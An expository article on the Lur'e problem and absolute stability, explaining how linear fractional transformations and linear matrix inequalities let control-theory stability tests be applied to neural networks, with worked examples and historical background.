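# Linear fractional transformations and the Lur'e problem in the analysis of neural networks

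## The Lur'e problem and what absolute stability means

The Lur'e problem comes from control theory, the study of how to make machines and other changing systems behave as intended. A linear system runs in a loop with one nonlinear component, of which an engineer knows only rough limits, and the problem is to determine whether the loop settles down for every component within those limits. Control theorists call this property absolute stability. A. I. Lur'e and V. N. Postnikov posed the problem in the Soviet Union in 1944. English texts spell Lur'e's name Lure, Lur'e, Lurie or Luré, which Kellett (2015), in *Classical Converse Theorems in Lyapunov's Second Method*, traces to the transliteration from Cyrillic.

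The Lur'e problem is relevant to neural networks because they also combine a linear part, the weight matrices, with simple scalar functions, the activation functions such as tanh or ReLU that each neuron applies to its input. A linear fractional transformation rearranges the network so that the weights form one linear block in a loop with the activation functions. Stability tests from control engineering then apply to the network, though they lose some precision and add some computing time.

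### A loop with one curved part

Take a carriage on a rail. A spring pulls it towards a mark, drag slows it a little, and a motor pushes it back whenever a sensor finds it off the mark. Two numbers describe the carriage at any moment, its distance y from the mark and its speed s. Together they form the state, the list of numbers from which the laws of motion determine everything that follows. In convenient units these laws are

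y' = s

s' = −y − 0.1s − 3w

where the prime means a rate of change in time and w is the motor's effort. The terms of the second line are the spring, the drag and the motor. Equations of this kind, which give the rate of change of the state, are state equations.

The motor takes its signal from the sensor, so w = φ(y) for some function φ. The position determines the push, which in turn changes the position, so the system has feedback. If φ(0) = 0, a carriage at rest at the mark stays there, so the state y = 0, s = 0 is an equilibrium. An equilibrium is stable if the system stays as close to it as we like whenever it starts close enough, and asymptotically stable if the system also converges to it from all nearby states. Convergence alone does not imply stability. Narendra and Taylor (1973), in *Frequency Domain Criteria for Absolute Stability*, mention a two-state system, due to Vinograd,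 that converges to its equilibrium from all nearby states even though the equilibrium is unstable. Asymptotic stability is global if the system converges to the equilibrium from every starting state.

An ideal motor would push in proportion to the distance, w = ky, with a constant gain k. The loop is then linear, s' = −(1 + 3k)y − 0.1s. A linear system x' = Ax is globally asymptotically stable exactly when every eigenvalue of the matrix A has a negative real part. For the carriage, the eigenvalues are the roots of λ² + 0.1λ + (1 + 3k), and both have negative real parts for every k from 0 to 1. A real motor does nothing until the signal exceeds some threshold, cannot push harder than its maximum, and responds nonlinearly in between.

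### The Lur'e system and the sector bound

A Lur'e system separates the curved part from everything else:

x' = Ax + Bw,  v = Cx,  w = φ(v).

Here x is the state vector, and the matrices A, B and C are known. The linear part turns the signal w into the signal v, and the function φ turns v back into w. The function is static, meaning that w depends only on the present value of v. For the carriage, A has the rows (0, 1) and (−1, −0.1), B is the column (0, −3), and C is the row (1, 0), which picks out the position.

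What the engineer knows about φ usually takes the form of a sector bound. The function lies in the sector from 0 to 1 when φ(0) = 0 and its graph stays between the horizontal axis and the line w = v:

0 ≤ v φ(v) ≤ v² for every v.

The factor v lets one formula cover both positive and negative inputs. For v ≠ 0, dividing by v² shows that the gain φ(v)/v, the ratio of output to input, lies between 0 and 1. The inequality w(v − w) ≥ 0 expresses the same bound using only products of the two signals. For a sector from slope α to slope β, it becomes (w − αv)(βv − w) ≥ 0.

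The function tanh lies in the sector from 0 to 1 because it passes through the origin and its slope, 1 − tanh²(v), is positive and never exceeds 1. Its graph therefore stays between the lines w = 0 and w = v. ReLU, max(0, v), equals v for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones, so its graph runs along the edges of the sector. A motor with a dead zone or a maximum force also fits, if its output never exceeds the ideal output w = v in magnitude. The logistic sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−v)) does not fit, because its value at 0 is ½. Subtracting ½ gives a function in the narrower sector from 0 to ¼.

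A Lur'e system is absolutely stable for a given sector if its equilibrium x = 0 is globally asymptotically stable for every φ in the sector. The system's matrices are fixed, and only φ varies.

### Why engineers wanted a guarantee for a whole class

The background to the problem is the steam engine, whose speed a Watt governor holds steady with spinning weights that move the steam valve. *The birth of the global stability theory* (Kuznetsov, Lobachev and colleagues, 2021) reports that about 75,000 engines in England alone had governors in 1868, yet engines often ran unsteadily and accidents were common. In 1877 I. A. Vyshnegradsky, a professor in Saint Petersburg, modelled engine and governor with equations that had one nonlinear term, for dry friction. He dropped the friction, worked out when the remaining linear system is stable, and conjectured that under the same conditions the engine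 with friction would settle from any starting state. A. A. Andronov and A. G. Maier proved the conjecture for that model in papers from 1945 onwards.

In 1944, Lur'e and Postnikov studied a loop with any linear part. They allowed φ to be any continuous function whose output has the same sign as its input, so its graph lies in the sector from 0 to infinity. Liberzon, in *Absolute Stability of Dynamical Systems*, credits B. V. Bulgakov with the idea of describing a component only by an angle that contains its graph. Bulgakov used it in 1942 while looking for conditions under which a controlled system does not oscillate.

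The problem arose from a practical difficulty with actuators, the devices, such as motors, valves and hydraulic rams, that turn control signals into forces. An engineer can design a linear controller that makes the modelled loop stable, but, as Kellett explains, the real actuator may have friction or a dead zone that the model leaves out. The actuator's input-output curve also changes in service, and Liberzon describes such changes as "initially unknown but inevitable". A stability proof for a whole sector still holds after wear changes the curve, as long as the curve stays inside the sector, whereas a proof for one measured curve would no longer apply.

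However, the sector also contains curves the actuator will never have. A loop with tanh in it can be stable even though some other curve in the sector from 0 to 1 would make the same loop oscillate. No test that uses only the sector can certify that loop. Control theorists call a test conservative when it fails to certify stable systems.

### Two conjectures and why they fail

M. A. Aizerman knew of Andronov and Maier's result from Andronov's seminar in Moscow, and in 1949 he asked whether Vyshnegradsky's shortcut works in general. Replacing φ with a constant gain k gives w = kv, and the loop becomes the linear system x' = (A + kBC)x. Aizerman's conjecture is that if this linear system is stable for every k in the sector's interval, then the nonlinear system is globally stable for every φ in the sector.

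The idea is appealing because eigenvalues determine whether a linear system is stable, so an engineer would only have to check them for each constant gain k in an interval. Also, at each value of v, every φ in the sector acts like one of the constant gains that passed the check.

But the gain φ(v)/v changes with v, so the loop passes through a sequence of stable linear systems as it moves, and such a sequence can be unstable. For example, suppose the carriage's motor follows a timetable instead of a fixed curve, with gain 0 while the carriage moves away from the mark and gain 1 while it returns. The pull towards the mark then has strength 1 on the way out and 4 on the way back. A carriage that leaves the mark at speed 1 gets as far as 0.93, and the stronger pull brings it back to the mark at speed 1.78. Its speed at the mark grows by a factor of 1.78 every half-swing, although the loop is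 stable at every constant gain from 0 to 1.

A fixed curve cannot keep adding energy to the carriage in this way, because at a given distance the motor then pushes equally hard in both directions of travel. With other linear parts, a fixed curve can still cause instability. In 1952 N. N. Krasovsky found a two-state system that satisfies Aizerman's hypothesis but has trajectories that run off to infinity, and V. A. Pliss constructed a three-state counterexample in 1956.

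R. E. Kalman proposed a more careful version in 1957, requiring the slope of φ, and not only the ratio φ(v)/v, to stay within the range of stable gains. This slope restriction excludes curves that stay inside the sector but climb or drop steeply. It implies the sector bound only when φ(0) = 0; *The Yakubovich S-Lemma Revisited* (2022) gives the example of a non-zero constant function, which has slope 0 everywhere but leaves the sector near the origin. Tanh and ReLU satisfy the restriction with slopes from 0 to 1.

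Kalman's conjecture took longer to refute. According to Liberzon, researchers long assumed it was true without a proof, until R. E. Fitts published four-state counterexamples in 1966. N. E. Barabanov later found mistakes in Fitts's work, constructed his own counterexamples, and proved that the conjecture holds for systems with up to three states. In discrete time, where the state moves in steps as in most recurrent neural networks, the conjecture fails even for two-state systems.

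In the typical counterexample, a stable equilibrium coexists with a stable oscillation. The system returns to the equilibrium from nearby starting points but can oscillate forever from others. Kuznetsov and colleagues call such an oscillation hidden, because no trajectory that starts close to an equilibrium leads to it. Simulations that start from small disturbances therefore miss it, as does any analysis of the system's linear approximation at the equilibrium. Such cases also occur in models of real systems, and Kuznetsov and colleagues cite a four-state model of flutter suppression and a model of the Watt governor with a servo motor.

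Stability for every constant gain in the sector is thus necessary for absolute stability, because the straight lines w = kv belong to the sector, but it is not sufficient. A version of Aizerman's conjecture does hold for positive systems, whose states never become negative. In general, however, a proof has to deal with the nonlinear motion.

### Lyapunov functions

A. M. Lyapunov showed in the 1890s how to do this without solving the equations. His method is to find a function V of the state that, like an energy, is zero at the equilibrium, positive everywhere else, and decreasing along every trajectory. The state then converges to the equilibrium from nearby starting points. To prove global stability, V must also grow without bound in every direction, a condition that E. A. Barbashin and Krasovsky added in 1952. Without it, a trajectory can go to infinity while V keeps decreasing. Their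 example of a function that fails this condition was V = x₂² + x₁²/(1 + x₁²), which never exceeds 1 along the x₁ axis.

For the carriage the physical energy does the work. Write Φ(y) for the integral of φ from 0 to y, and take

V = ½s² + ½y² + 3Φ(y),

which is the energy of motion, the energy in the spring, and a term that treats the motor as a second, nonlinear spring. Since φ(y) has the same sign as y, Φ is never negative. The rate of change of V is s·s' + y·s + 3φ(y)·s. Substituting s' = −y − 0.1s − 3φ(y) cancels everything except −0.1s². The energy therefore falls whenever the carriage moves, and away from the mark the carriage cannot stay at rest, because the spring and the motor both pull it back. The calculation never used the shape of φ beyond the sector bound, so it proves absolute stability.

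This V, a quadratic expression in the state plus an integral of the nonlinearity, is of the type that Lur'e and Postnikov introduced in 1944. The integral is necessary here. Suppose a purely quadratic V fell along every motion both at gain 0 and at gain 1. At a given state its rate of change depends linearly on the gain, so it would also fall at every gain between, and would keep falling while the gain switched back and forth. But the switched carriage speeds up, so no such V exists. The integral term works because it relies on φ being one fixed curve.

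Lyapunov's method doesn't provide a way to find V. In *Lyapunov Functions for the Problem of Lur'e in Automatic Control* (1963), Kalman stated the problem of Lur'e as finding necessary and sufficient conditions on the linear part for the existence of a V of the quadratic-plus-integral type that proves global stability for every φ in the class. This question is narrower than absolute stability, since a loop may still be stable when no V of this type exists. The circle and Popov criteria, the classical tests from this period, let an engineer answer such questions from a graph of the linear part's frequency response.

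### Linear matrix inequalities

For a linear system x' = Ax, we can find V by algebra. We try V = xᵀPx, where P is a symmetric matrix and xᵀ is x written as a row. Along a motion, V changes at the rate xᵀ(AᵀP + PA)x, so V proves stability if P has only positive eigenvalues and AᵀP + PA has only negative ones. Lyapunov showed that such a P exists exactly when the system is stable. For the carriage with its motor switched off, the matrix P with rows (20.1, 1) and (1, 20) makes AᵀP + PA equal to −2 times the identity matrix, so V falls at the rate 2(y² + s²).

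Both conditions on P are linear matrix inequalities (LMIs). Boyd, El Ghaoui and colleagues (1994), in *Linear Matrix Inequalities in System and Control Theory*, write the general form as

F₀ + z₁F₁ + … + zₘFₘ > 0,

where the Fs are given symmetric matrices, the zs are unknown numbers, and "> 0" means that every eigenvalue of the sum is positive. In the carriage example the unknowns are the three different entries of P. A semidefinite program (SDP) asks for the smallest value of a linear function of the unknowns under such constraints, for instance the tightest bound on a system's output that a given kind of V can prove.

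Computers solve these problems reliably because the set of solutions is convex, meaning that if two choices of the unknowns satisfy the inequality, so does every choice on the straight line between them. A search therefore cannot get stuck at a point that is only locally best. Each failed guess also yields a flat boundary with all solutions on one side, and the ellipsoid algorithm closes in on a solution by repeatedly discarding the other side. Interior-point methods, which are much faster in practice, stay inside the permitted region by using a penalty that grows to infinity at its edge. The computing time for both methods grows only as a power of the problem's size, though large systems can still take a long time. When no solution exists, a companion problem provides a proof.

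Lur'e and his contemporaries solved their inequalities by hand, which limited them to systems with two or three states. The graphical criteria of the 1960s worked for larger linear parts but, according to Boyd and colleagues, did not extend usefully to more than one nonlinearity. In the early 1980s E. S. Pyatnitskii and V. I. Skorodinskii rewrote the Lur'e problem with several nonlinearities as a convex problem in LMIs and solved it with the ellipsoid algorithm. Y. Nesterov and A. Nemirovskii developed interior-point methods for LMIs in 1988.

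A neural network needs the version with several nonlinearities, since it has one for every neuron. *Existence of Stable Lur'e Systems for Which the O'Shea-Zames-Falb Stability Test Fails* (Kharitenko, 2026) lists neural-network controllers among the applications that have revived interest in Lur'e systems. The simple recurrent network x' = −x + W tanh(x), where W is the weight matrix and tanh acts on each entry of x, is already in Lur'e form, with A equal to minus the identity matrix, B equal to W and C equal to the identity. A network with many layers takes some rearranging, but it also consists of linear maps with known weights and scalar functions in a known sector.

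## Linear fractional transformations: separating a network's weights from its activation functions

A layered network alternates between weights and activation functions, whereas a Lur'e system keeps its linear parts in one block and its nonlinear parts in another. A linear fractional transformation (LFT) converts the first form to the second by writing the system as a known linear block in feedback with a second block, Δ, that holds everything nonlinear or uncertain. Control engineers adopted LFTs to analyse machines whose physical constants they knew only roughly. The algebra is the same for a network, and the rewriting is exact because it only rearranges the weights.

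### The two loop equations

Call the system's outside input u and its outside output e. The block Δ receives a signal v and returns w = Δv, and the linear block computes v and e from w and u:

v = M₁₁w + M₁₂u

e = M₂₁w + M₂₂u

The four coefficients are the blocks of one matrix M. If Δ is also a matrix, we can eliminate v and w. Substituting w = Δv into the first equation gives (I − M₁₁Δ)v = M₁₂u, where I is the identity matrix. When I − M₁₁Δ has an inverse, this equation determines v, and the second one then gives e = F(M, Δ)u with

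F(M, Δ) = M₂₂ + M₂₁Δ(I − M₁₁Δ)⁻¹M₁₂.

M₂₂ maps the input directly to the output, so F = M₂₂ when Δ = 0. M₁₂ carries the input to Δ, and M₂₁ carries the output of Δ to the overall output. M₁₁ feeds the output of Δ back to its own input, and this feedback produces the inverse in F. Engineers call F the upper LFT because their diagrams draw Δ above M. The lower LFT closes the loop through M₂₂ instead.

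The name comes from the case where all the blocks are single numbers. The formula is then a fraction,

F = (M₂₂ + (M₁₂M₂₁ − M₁₁M₂₂)Δ) / (1 − M₁₁Δ),

whose numerator and denominator are both linear in Δ. Mathematicians also call such a map of one variable a Möbius transformation. With matrices, multiplication by an inverse replaces the division.

Suppose the carriage on its rail has mass 1 + 0.2δ, with δ unknown between −1 and 1. A force u gives it the acceleration e = u/(1 + 0.2δ), or e = u − 0.2δe. Setting v = e and w = δv makes the right side of both loop equations −0.2w + u, so both rows of M are (−0.2, 1). The formula gives 1 − 0.2δ/(1 + 0.2δ), which equals 1/(1 + 0.2δ), as required. This replaces division by an unknown mass with a feedback loop whose coefficients are known. The formula fails only at δ = −5, where the mass is zero and the equations are satisfied by no acceleration if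 u is non-zero and by every acceleration if u = 0. *The Complex Structured Singular Value* (Packard and Doyle, 1993) treats a mass, a spring and a damper together in this way, with one constant matrix and a Δ that has the three unknowns on its diagonal.

### Robust control and the structured singular value

The mathematician Raymond Redheffer laid much of the groundwork in papers from 1959 and 1960, but control theorists arrived at LFTs largely on their own. By the late 1970s they could calculate how much uncertainty a loop tolerates when Δ is a single matrix of bounded size with no known pattern. Packard and Doyle recall that this description was too crude for many applications. For example, an uncertain mass and an uncertain stiffness are separate unknowns, so Δ is diagonal, and a test that allows every full matrix includes interactions that cannot occur. M. G. Safonov studied uncertainty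 with such a pattern in 1978, and John Doyle developed a measure for it, the structured singular value μ, in 1982. Redheffer's papers became well known in the field only after that. In their 1991 *Review of LFTs, LMIs, and μ*, Doyle, Packard and Zhou made LFTs as central to what they called "postmodern" control theory as transfer functions had been to classical control and state equations to modern control.

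The size of Δ is its largest singular value, the greatest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. For a fixed pattern of Δ, such as diagonal, μ(M₁₁) is 1 divided by the size of the smallest Δ of that pattern for which I − M₁₁Δ has no inverse, or 0 if no such Δ exists. For the uncertain mass, the smallest such Δ has |δ| = 5, so μ = 0.2. The loop equations have a unique solution for every Δ of that pattern with size up to 1 exactly when μ(M₁₁) < 1.

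The pattern of Δ can greatly affect μ. Let M₁₁ have the rows (0, 10) and (0.1, 0). If Δ can be any matrix, one with 0.1 in its lower left corner and zeros elsewhere makes I − M₁₁Δ singular. If Δ is diagonal with entries δ₁ and δ₂, the determinant of I − M₁₁Δ is 1 − δ₁δ₂, which is zero only if at least one entry has size 1 or more. So μ is 10 for full matrices and 1 for diagonal ones, and a test that ignored the pattern would overestimate μ by a factor of ten for diagonal Δ.

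Computing μ exactly is hard in general, so engineers bound it from both sides. The upper bound uses a change of units. Multiplying both vᵢ and wᵢ by the same positive number sᵢ leaves a diagonal Δ unchanged but turns M₁₁ into SM₁₁S⁻¹, where S is the diagonal matrix of the sᵢ. In the example, S with diagonal (1, 10) gives a matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), whose largest singular value is 1, which equals μ. The search for the best S is a linear matrix inequality, and its free variables play the same role as the multipliers in tests for nonlinear loops. Packard and Doyle report that engineers at Honeywell usually found the upper and lower bounds within a few percent of each other. The upper bound is exact when Δ consists of at most three unrepeated complex blocks. When the unknowns must be real, as masses are, the exact problem is NP-hard, and every known exact method can take time that grows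 exponentially with the number of unknowns.

μ can also test performance. Suppose we want the output of F(M, Δ) to be smaller than its input for every Δ of size up to 1. Packard and Doyle connect e back to u through an extra, fictitious block, also of size up to 1, and compute μ for the whole matrix M with the enlarged pattern. By their "Main Loop" theorem, the requirement holds for every such Δ exactly when this μ is below 1.

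### How a Lur'e nonlinearity differs from uncertainty

In robust control, Δ is mostly linear and unknown. Peet's *LMIs for Robust Control in the LFT Framework* lists the usual kinds as unknown numbers in an interval, matrices of bounded size, and unknown linear systems of bounded gain, each either constant or varying in time. In a Lur'e system, Δ is instead a static function φ, which for a network acts on each entry of v separately. The inverse in the formula no longer makes sense as a matrix inverse, but the loop equations still make sense with w = φ(v) in place of w = Δv, and F(M, φ) denotes the map from u to e that they define. *Data-Driven Stability and Performance Analysis of Lurye Systems* (Vahedi Noori and Seiler, 2026) uses the notation in this sense.

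A function φ in the sector from 0 to 1 satisfies w = ½(1 + δ)v for some δ between −1 and 1. This δ resembles an unknown mass, except that it changes with v, so a test that covers only constant δ would wrongly classify the counterexamples to Aizerman's conjecture as stable. Doyle and his co-authors therefore distinguish μ, which applies to linear perturbations that stay constant in time, from a stricter test that requires one scaling S for all frequencies and also covers nonlinear and time-varying perturbations. Any loop that passes the stricter test also passes the μ test, but the gap between the two tests can be arbitrarily large.

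In a neural network, Δ is fully known, because anyone who has the network knows that φ is tanh or ReLU. Analysts deliberately discard some of this information by treating φ as uncertain within a sector, which makes the problem convex. The linear part, however, may be unknown. Vahedi Noori and Seiler assume bounds on the nonlinearity but no model of the linear part, and they use recorded signals instead. In a noise-free example with four states, 24 time steps of data gave the same bounds on the loop's gain as the exact matrices.

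### Connected LFTs form one LFT

Suppose one LFT has the matrix M and the block Δ₁, and a second has the matrix P and the block Δ₂ and takes the output of the first as its input. Substituting the first output, M₂₁w₁ + M₂₂u, into the second pair of loop equations gives

v₁ = M₁₁w₁ + M₁₂u

v₂ = P₁₂M₂₁w₁ + P₁₁w₂ + P₁₂M₂₂u

e = P₂₂M₂₁w₁ + P₂₁w₂ + P₂₂M₂₂u.

These are the loop equations of a single LFT. Its internal signals are the stacked vectors (v₁, v₂) and (w₁, w₂), and its Δ has Δ₁ and Δ₂ on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Doyle and colleagues give similar formulas for adding two LFTs and for inverting one, and the same substitution works for feedback connections, provided the resulting equations have a solution. However complicated the diagram, we can collect the known matrices into one block and the Δs into another. The zeros off the diagonal make patterned uncertainty common, because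 the whole system has a patterned Δ even if each component's Δ is unpatterned.

As a result, a machine's uncertainty and a controller's activation functions can share one block. Give the carriage a spring of stiffness 1 + 0.2δ and let a single neuron, tanh(y), set the motor's effort from the distance y. With s the speed, the equations are

y' = s

s' = −y − 0.1s − 0.2w₁ − 3w₂

w₁ = δy,  w₂ = tanh(y).

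Here the diagonal entries of Δ are the number δ and the function tanh. An analysis can use a size limit for δ and a sector for tanh.

Δ can also contain the time delay in a discrete-time system. The system x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t has a one-step delay that takes x_{t+1} as input and outputs x_t. The state equations are then an LFT whose Δ is the delay, with A in the position of M₁₁. Lu, Zhou and Doyle, in *Stabilization of uncertain linear systems*, describe a system by an LFT on delays and uncertain parts together, which lets them extend familiar state-space methods to uncertain systems.

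### The matrix N of a network

One layer of a network, e = φ(Wu + b), is already a small LFT with a constant added: v = Wu + b, w = φ(v) and e = w. Its M₁₁ is zero because no neuron in the layer feeds another. Connecting the layers one after another by the rule above gives the whole network. Yin, Seiler and Arcak (2020), in *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, stack the inputs of all the activation functions into one vector v and their outputs into one vector w, and write

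(output, v) = N (input, w, 1),  w = φ(v).

The last entry of the vector on the right is the constant 1, which multiplies the biases. For a feedforward network with two hidden layers, N looks like this, with one block of rows for each quantity on the left and one block of columns for each quantity on the right:

| | input u | w¹ | w² | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| output e | 0 | 0 | W³ | b³ |
| v¹ | W¹ | 0 | 0 | b¹ |
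| v² | 0 | W² | 0 | b² |

The rows give the network's equations, v¹ = W¹u + b¹, v² = W²w¹ + b², and e = W³w² + b³. N is the matrix M of the LFT, except that its rows are in a different order and it has an extra column for the biases. The block M₁₁ takes w to v, and for a network we will call it D. In a deeper network, D has the weights W², W³ and so on just below its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

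Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, instead put the input and all the activation outputs into one vector **x**. They write B**x** = φ(A**x** + b), where A contains the weights and B picks out the activation outputs. The two forms are equivalent, since A**x** + b is v and B**x** is w.

A network with two neurons is small enough to write out in full:

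f(x) = tanh(x + 1) + tanh(1 − x) − 0.5.

Its graph is a bump that peaks at about 1.02 at x = 0 and falls towards −0.5 on both sides. One choice of weights that produces it has −1 and −1 in the first layer with biases −1 and 1, then output weights −1 and 1 with output bias −0.5. The neurons receive v₁ = −x − 1 and v₂ = −x + 1, and the output is −tanh(v₁) + tanh(v₂) − 0.5. Because tanh(−a) = −tanh(a), this equals f(x). The matrix N is

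| | x | w₁ | w₂ | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 0 | −1 | 1 | −0.5 |
| v₁ | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| v₂ | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

At x = 0, v = (−1, 1), so w = tanh(v) = (−0.762, 0.762), and the top row gives f = 0.762 + 0.762 − 0.5 = 1.02. The two-by-two block in the middle, D, is zero, as it is for any network with one hidden layer.

A recurrent network carries a state x_t from one step to the next, so its "input" is the pair (x_t, u_t) and its "output" includes the next state. For the simple network x_{t+1} = tanh(Wx_t + Uu_t + b), the matrix is

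| | x_t | u_t | w_t | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x_{t+1} | 0 | 0 | I | 0 |
| v_t | W | U | 0 | b |

In a more general recurrent network, the next state and the output can each combine the current state, the activations and the input. If several layers run within one time step, their weights appear below the diagonal of D, as in the feedforward case.

An implicit network lets D be any matrix. The activations are then a solution of

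w = φ(Dw + Cu + b),

with w on both sides. Junnarkar, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *Synthesis of Stabilizing Recurrent Equilibrium Network Controllers*, interpret w as the output of an infinitely deep network that has the weights D in every layer and receives the input afresh at each one. Revay, Wang and Manchester (2021), in *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks*, combine such a layer with a recurrent state, and show that deep feedforward networks are the special case in which D has the pattern described above.

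### Well-posedness

A feedback loop is well-posed if its equations have exactly one solution for every input. A feedforward network is always well-posed because its D is strictly lower triangular, meaning that every non-zero entry lies below the diagonal. Each neuron therefore depends only on neurons earlier in the list, so we can compute v₁ from the input, then w₁, then v₂, and so on. For any diagonal matrix Δ, I − DΔ is lower triangular with ones on its diagonal, so its determinant is 1 and μ(D) = 0.

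With cycles in D, well-posedness can fail. Take one ReLU neuron that feeds itself with weight 2:

w = max(0, 2w + u).

At u = −1 there are two solutions, w = 0 and w = 1. At u = 1 there is none, because w cannot be negative and 2w + 1 is larger than w for every w ≥ 0. Repeatedly applying the right-hand side from w = 0 then gives 1, 3, 7 and so on, growing without bound. Checking only the two slopes of ReLU would not reveal the problem, since 1 − 2k is non-zero at both k = 0 and k = 1 but vanishes at k = ½, which lies inside the sector.

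For activation functions with slopes between 0 and 1, such as tanh and ReLU, there is a convenient sufficient condition, which Revay and colleagues take from earlier work on implicit networks. The loop is well-posed if some diagonal matrix Λ with positive entries makes

2Λ − ΛD − DᵀΛ

positive definite, meaning that all its eigenvalues are positive. This is a linear matrix inequality in Λ, so a computer can search for it.

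To see why it rules out a second solution, suppose w and w′ both solve the equations for the same input, and let a = w − w′. The inputs of the neurons then differ by Da. A function with slopes between 0 and 1 moves in the same direction as its input and by no more, so aᵢ((Da)ᵢ − aᵢ) ≥ 0 for each neuron i. Multiplying each of these inequalities by 2λᵢ, where λᵢ is the matching entry of Λ, and adding them up gives

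aᵀ(2Λ − ΛD − DᵀΛ)a ≤ 0.

If the matrix in the middle is positive definite, this is possible only when a = 0, so the two solutions are the same.

For a single neuron the condition reduces to D < 1, so every negative weight satisfies it, however large in magnitude, but a weight of 2 does not. Two neurons that feed only each other, with weights p and q, satisfy the condition for some Λ exactly when pq < 1. With p = 10 and q = 0.05, for example, Λ = I fails but Λ = diag(1, 200) works. Choosing Λ can compensate for a difference in units between the neurons, as the scaling S does for μ.

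Existence takes one more piece of algebra, which control engineers call a loop transformation. Write φ(v) = ½v + ½ψ(v), where ψ(v) = 2φ(v) − v has slopes between −1 and 1. For ReLU, ψ(v) is simply |v|. The term ½v is linear, so we can move it into the linear block. If z = ψ(v) and c stands for everything the input and biases contribute to v, then v = ½D(v + z) + c, and solving for v gives

v = Ez + (I − ½D)⁻¹c,  E = (I − ½D)⁻¹ · ½D.

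Junnarkar and colleagues use this form to prove that a solution exists. They measure the length of a vector z by the square root of zᵀΛz. If E shortens every vector in this measure, and ψ never increases the distance between two vectors, then the map from z to ψ(Ez + (I − ½D)⁻¹c) brings any two points closer together by at least a fixed factor. It therefore has exactly one fixed point. For slopes between 0 and 1, E shortens every vector exactly when the condition on 2Λ − ΛD − DᵀΛ holds. Their matrix inequality for proving stability already includes this condition, so a controller with slope-restricted activations that satisfies the inequality needs no separate check that a solution exists.

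The transformation also explains why the single ReLU fails. With D = 2, the matrix I − ½D is zero, so the linear terms in v cancel, leaving |v| = −u. This equation has two solutions at u = −1 and none at u = 1.

Even when a solution exists, repeated substitution may not find it. With D = −5 and u = 1, the equation w = max(0, −5w + 1) has the single solution w = 1/6, but repeated substitution from w = 0 alternates between 1 and 0 forever. Iterating on z instead multiplies the error by at most 5/7 each time. This amounts to the Peaceman–Rachford algorithm with a step size of 1, which Revay and colleagues found reliable and efficient for implicit networks. They also offer the simpler option of forcing D to be strictly lower triangular. The network then needs no iteration, and in their experience the results are often about as good.

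The condition guarantees well-posedness for a class of activation functions, but a particular network can be well-posed without meeting it. The logistic sigmoid has slopes of at most ¼, so a sigmoid neuron that feeds itself with weight 3 has one solution for every input, even though 3 is greater than 1. The neuron meets the condition if the activation function is rescaled first.

### Removing the biases

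N still differs from the linear part of a Lur'e system in its last column, because the equations of a Lur'e system have no constant terms. A Lur'e system also has its equilibrium at zero, with φ(0) = 0, while a network with biases generally has its equilibrium somewhere else.

Yin and colleagues remove the biases by measuring every signal from its equilibrium value. Suppose a network controls a machine with state x, and x\* is an equilibrium of the loop. Running x\* through the network gives the matching command u\* and the neuron values v\* and w\*, which satisfy (u\*, v\*) = N(x\*, w\*, 1). Subtracting this from the general equation (u, v) = N(x, w, 1) cancels the column of biases, because the constant 1 is the same on both sides. The deviations x̃ = x − x\*, ṽ = v − v\* and w̃ = w − w\* obey the same linear equations as before without the constants. The biases now affect only the activation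 functions, which become

φ̃ᵢ(ṽᵢ) = φ(vᵢ\* + ṽᵢ) − φ(vᵢ\*).

The functions φ̃ᵢ satisfy φ̃ᵢ(0) = 0, and since shifting a graph doesn't change its slopes, they lie in the sector from 0 to 1 whenever φ has slopes between 0 and 1. Subtracting ½ from the logistic sigmoid, as we did to fit it into a sector, is the case vᵢ\* = 0. A feedforward network on its own has no equilibrium, but the biases also cancel when we subtract the equations for two different inputs, as we need to do to measure how sensitive the network is to its input.

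The two-neuron network becomes a dynamical system if we feed its output back as its next input, x_{t+1} = f(x_t). Its only equilibrium is x\* ≈ 0.715, where v\* ≈ (−1.715, 0.285) and w\* ≈ (−0.937, 0.278). In deviations from these values the system is

x̃_{t+1} = −w̃₁ + w̃₂,  ṽ₁ = ṽ₂ = −x̃_t,

w̃₁ = tanh(ṽ₁ − 1.715) + 0.937,  w̃₂ = tanh(ṽ₂ + 0.285) − 0.278.

This is a discrete-time Lur'e system with A = 0, B = (−1, 1) and C the column (−1, −1). Both neurons originally used tanh, but the shifted functions are different curves, with slopes of about 0.12 and 0.92 at the equilibrium. A test that relies on all neurons sharing one activation function therefore cannot simply treat the shifted functions as identical.

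## Describing activation functions by quadratic constraints

A network in LFT form has one nonlinear block, which maps the vector v of neuron inputs to the vector w of neuron outputs. Tests for stability and sensitivity replace this block with inequalities that v and w always satisfy, and prove the claim for every pair of signals that satisfies them. The inequalities are quadratic because the other terms in the proof, such as a Lyapunov function xᵀPx or the squared length of a signal, are also quadratic, so a computer can add them all in one matrix. The test is conservative if the inequalities omit much of the information about the activation functions. A false inequality is worse because the test can then certify a network that lacks the property. A well-known method for neural networks had this fault when it appeared in 2019.

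### One weight per neuron

If φ lies in the sector from 0 to 1 and w = φ(v), then w and v − w never have opposite signs, so w(v − w) ≥ 0. Doubling this inequality gives the matrix form

(v, w) M (v, w)ᵀ = 2w(v − w) ≥ 0,

where M has the rows (0, 1) and (1, −2). An inequality of this form, with any symmetric M, is a quadratic constraint.

In a network every neuron has its own constraint. We may multiply each one by a weight λᵢ ≥ 0 and add them up:

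λ₁w₁(v₁ − w₁) + … + λₙwₙ(vₙ − wₙ) = wᵀΛ(v − w) ≥ 0.

Here Λ is the diagonal matrix of the weights, and it is the multiplier that a test searches for. Suppose we want to prove that some quadratic expression q(v, w) is never positive when w = φ(v). It is enough to find weights for which

q(v, w) + 2wᵀΛ(v − w) ≤ 0

for all v and w, including pairs that the network never produces. For the pairs it does produce, the second term is at least 0, so q is at most 0. The search for Λ is a linear matrix inequality. For a single neuron with q = w² − v², for instance, the weight λ = 1 turns the left side into −(v − w)², which proves that the neuron never makes a signal larger.

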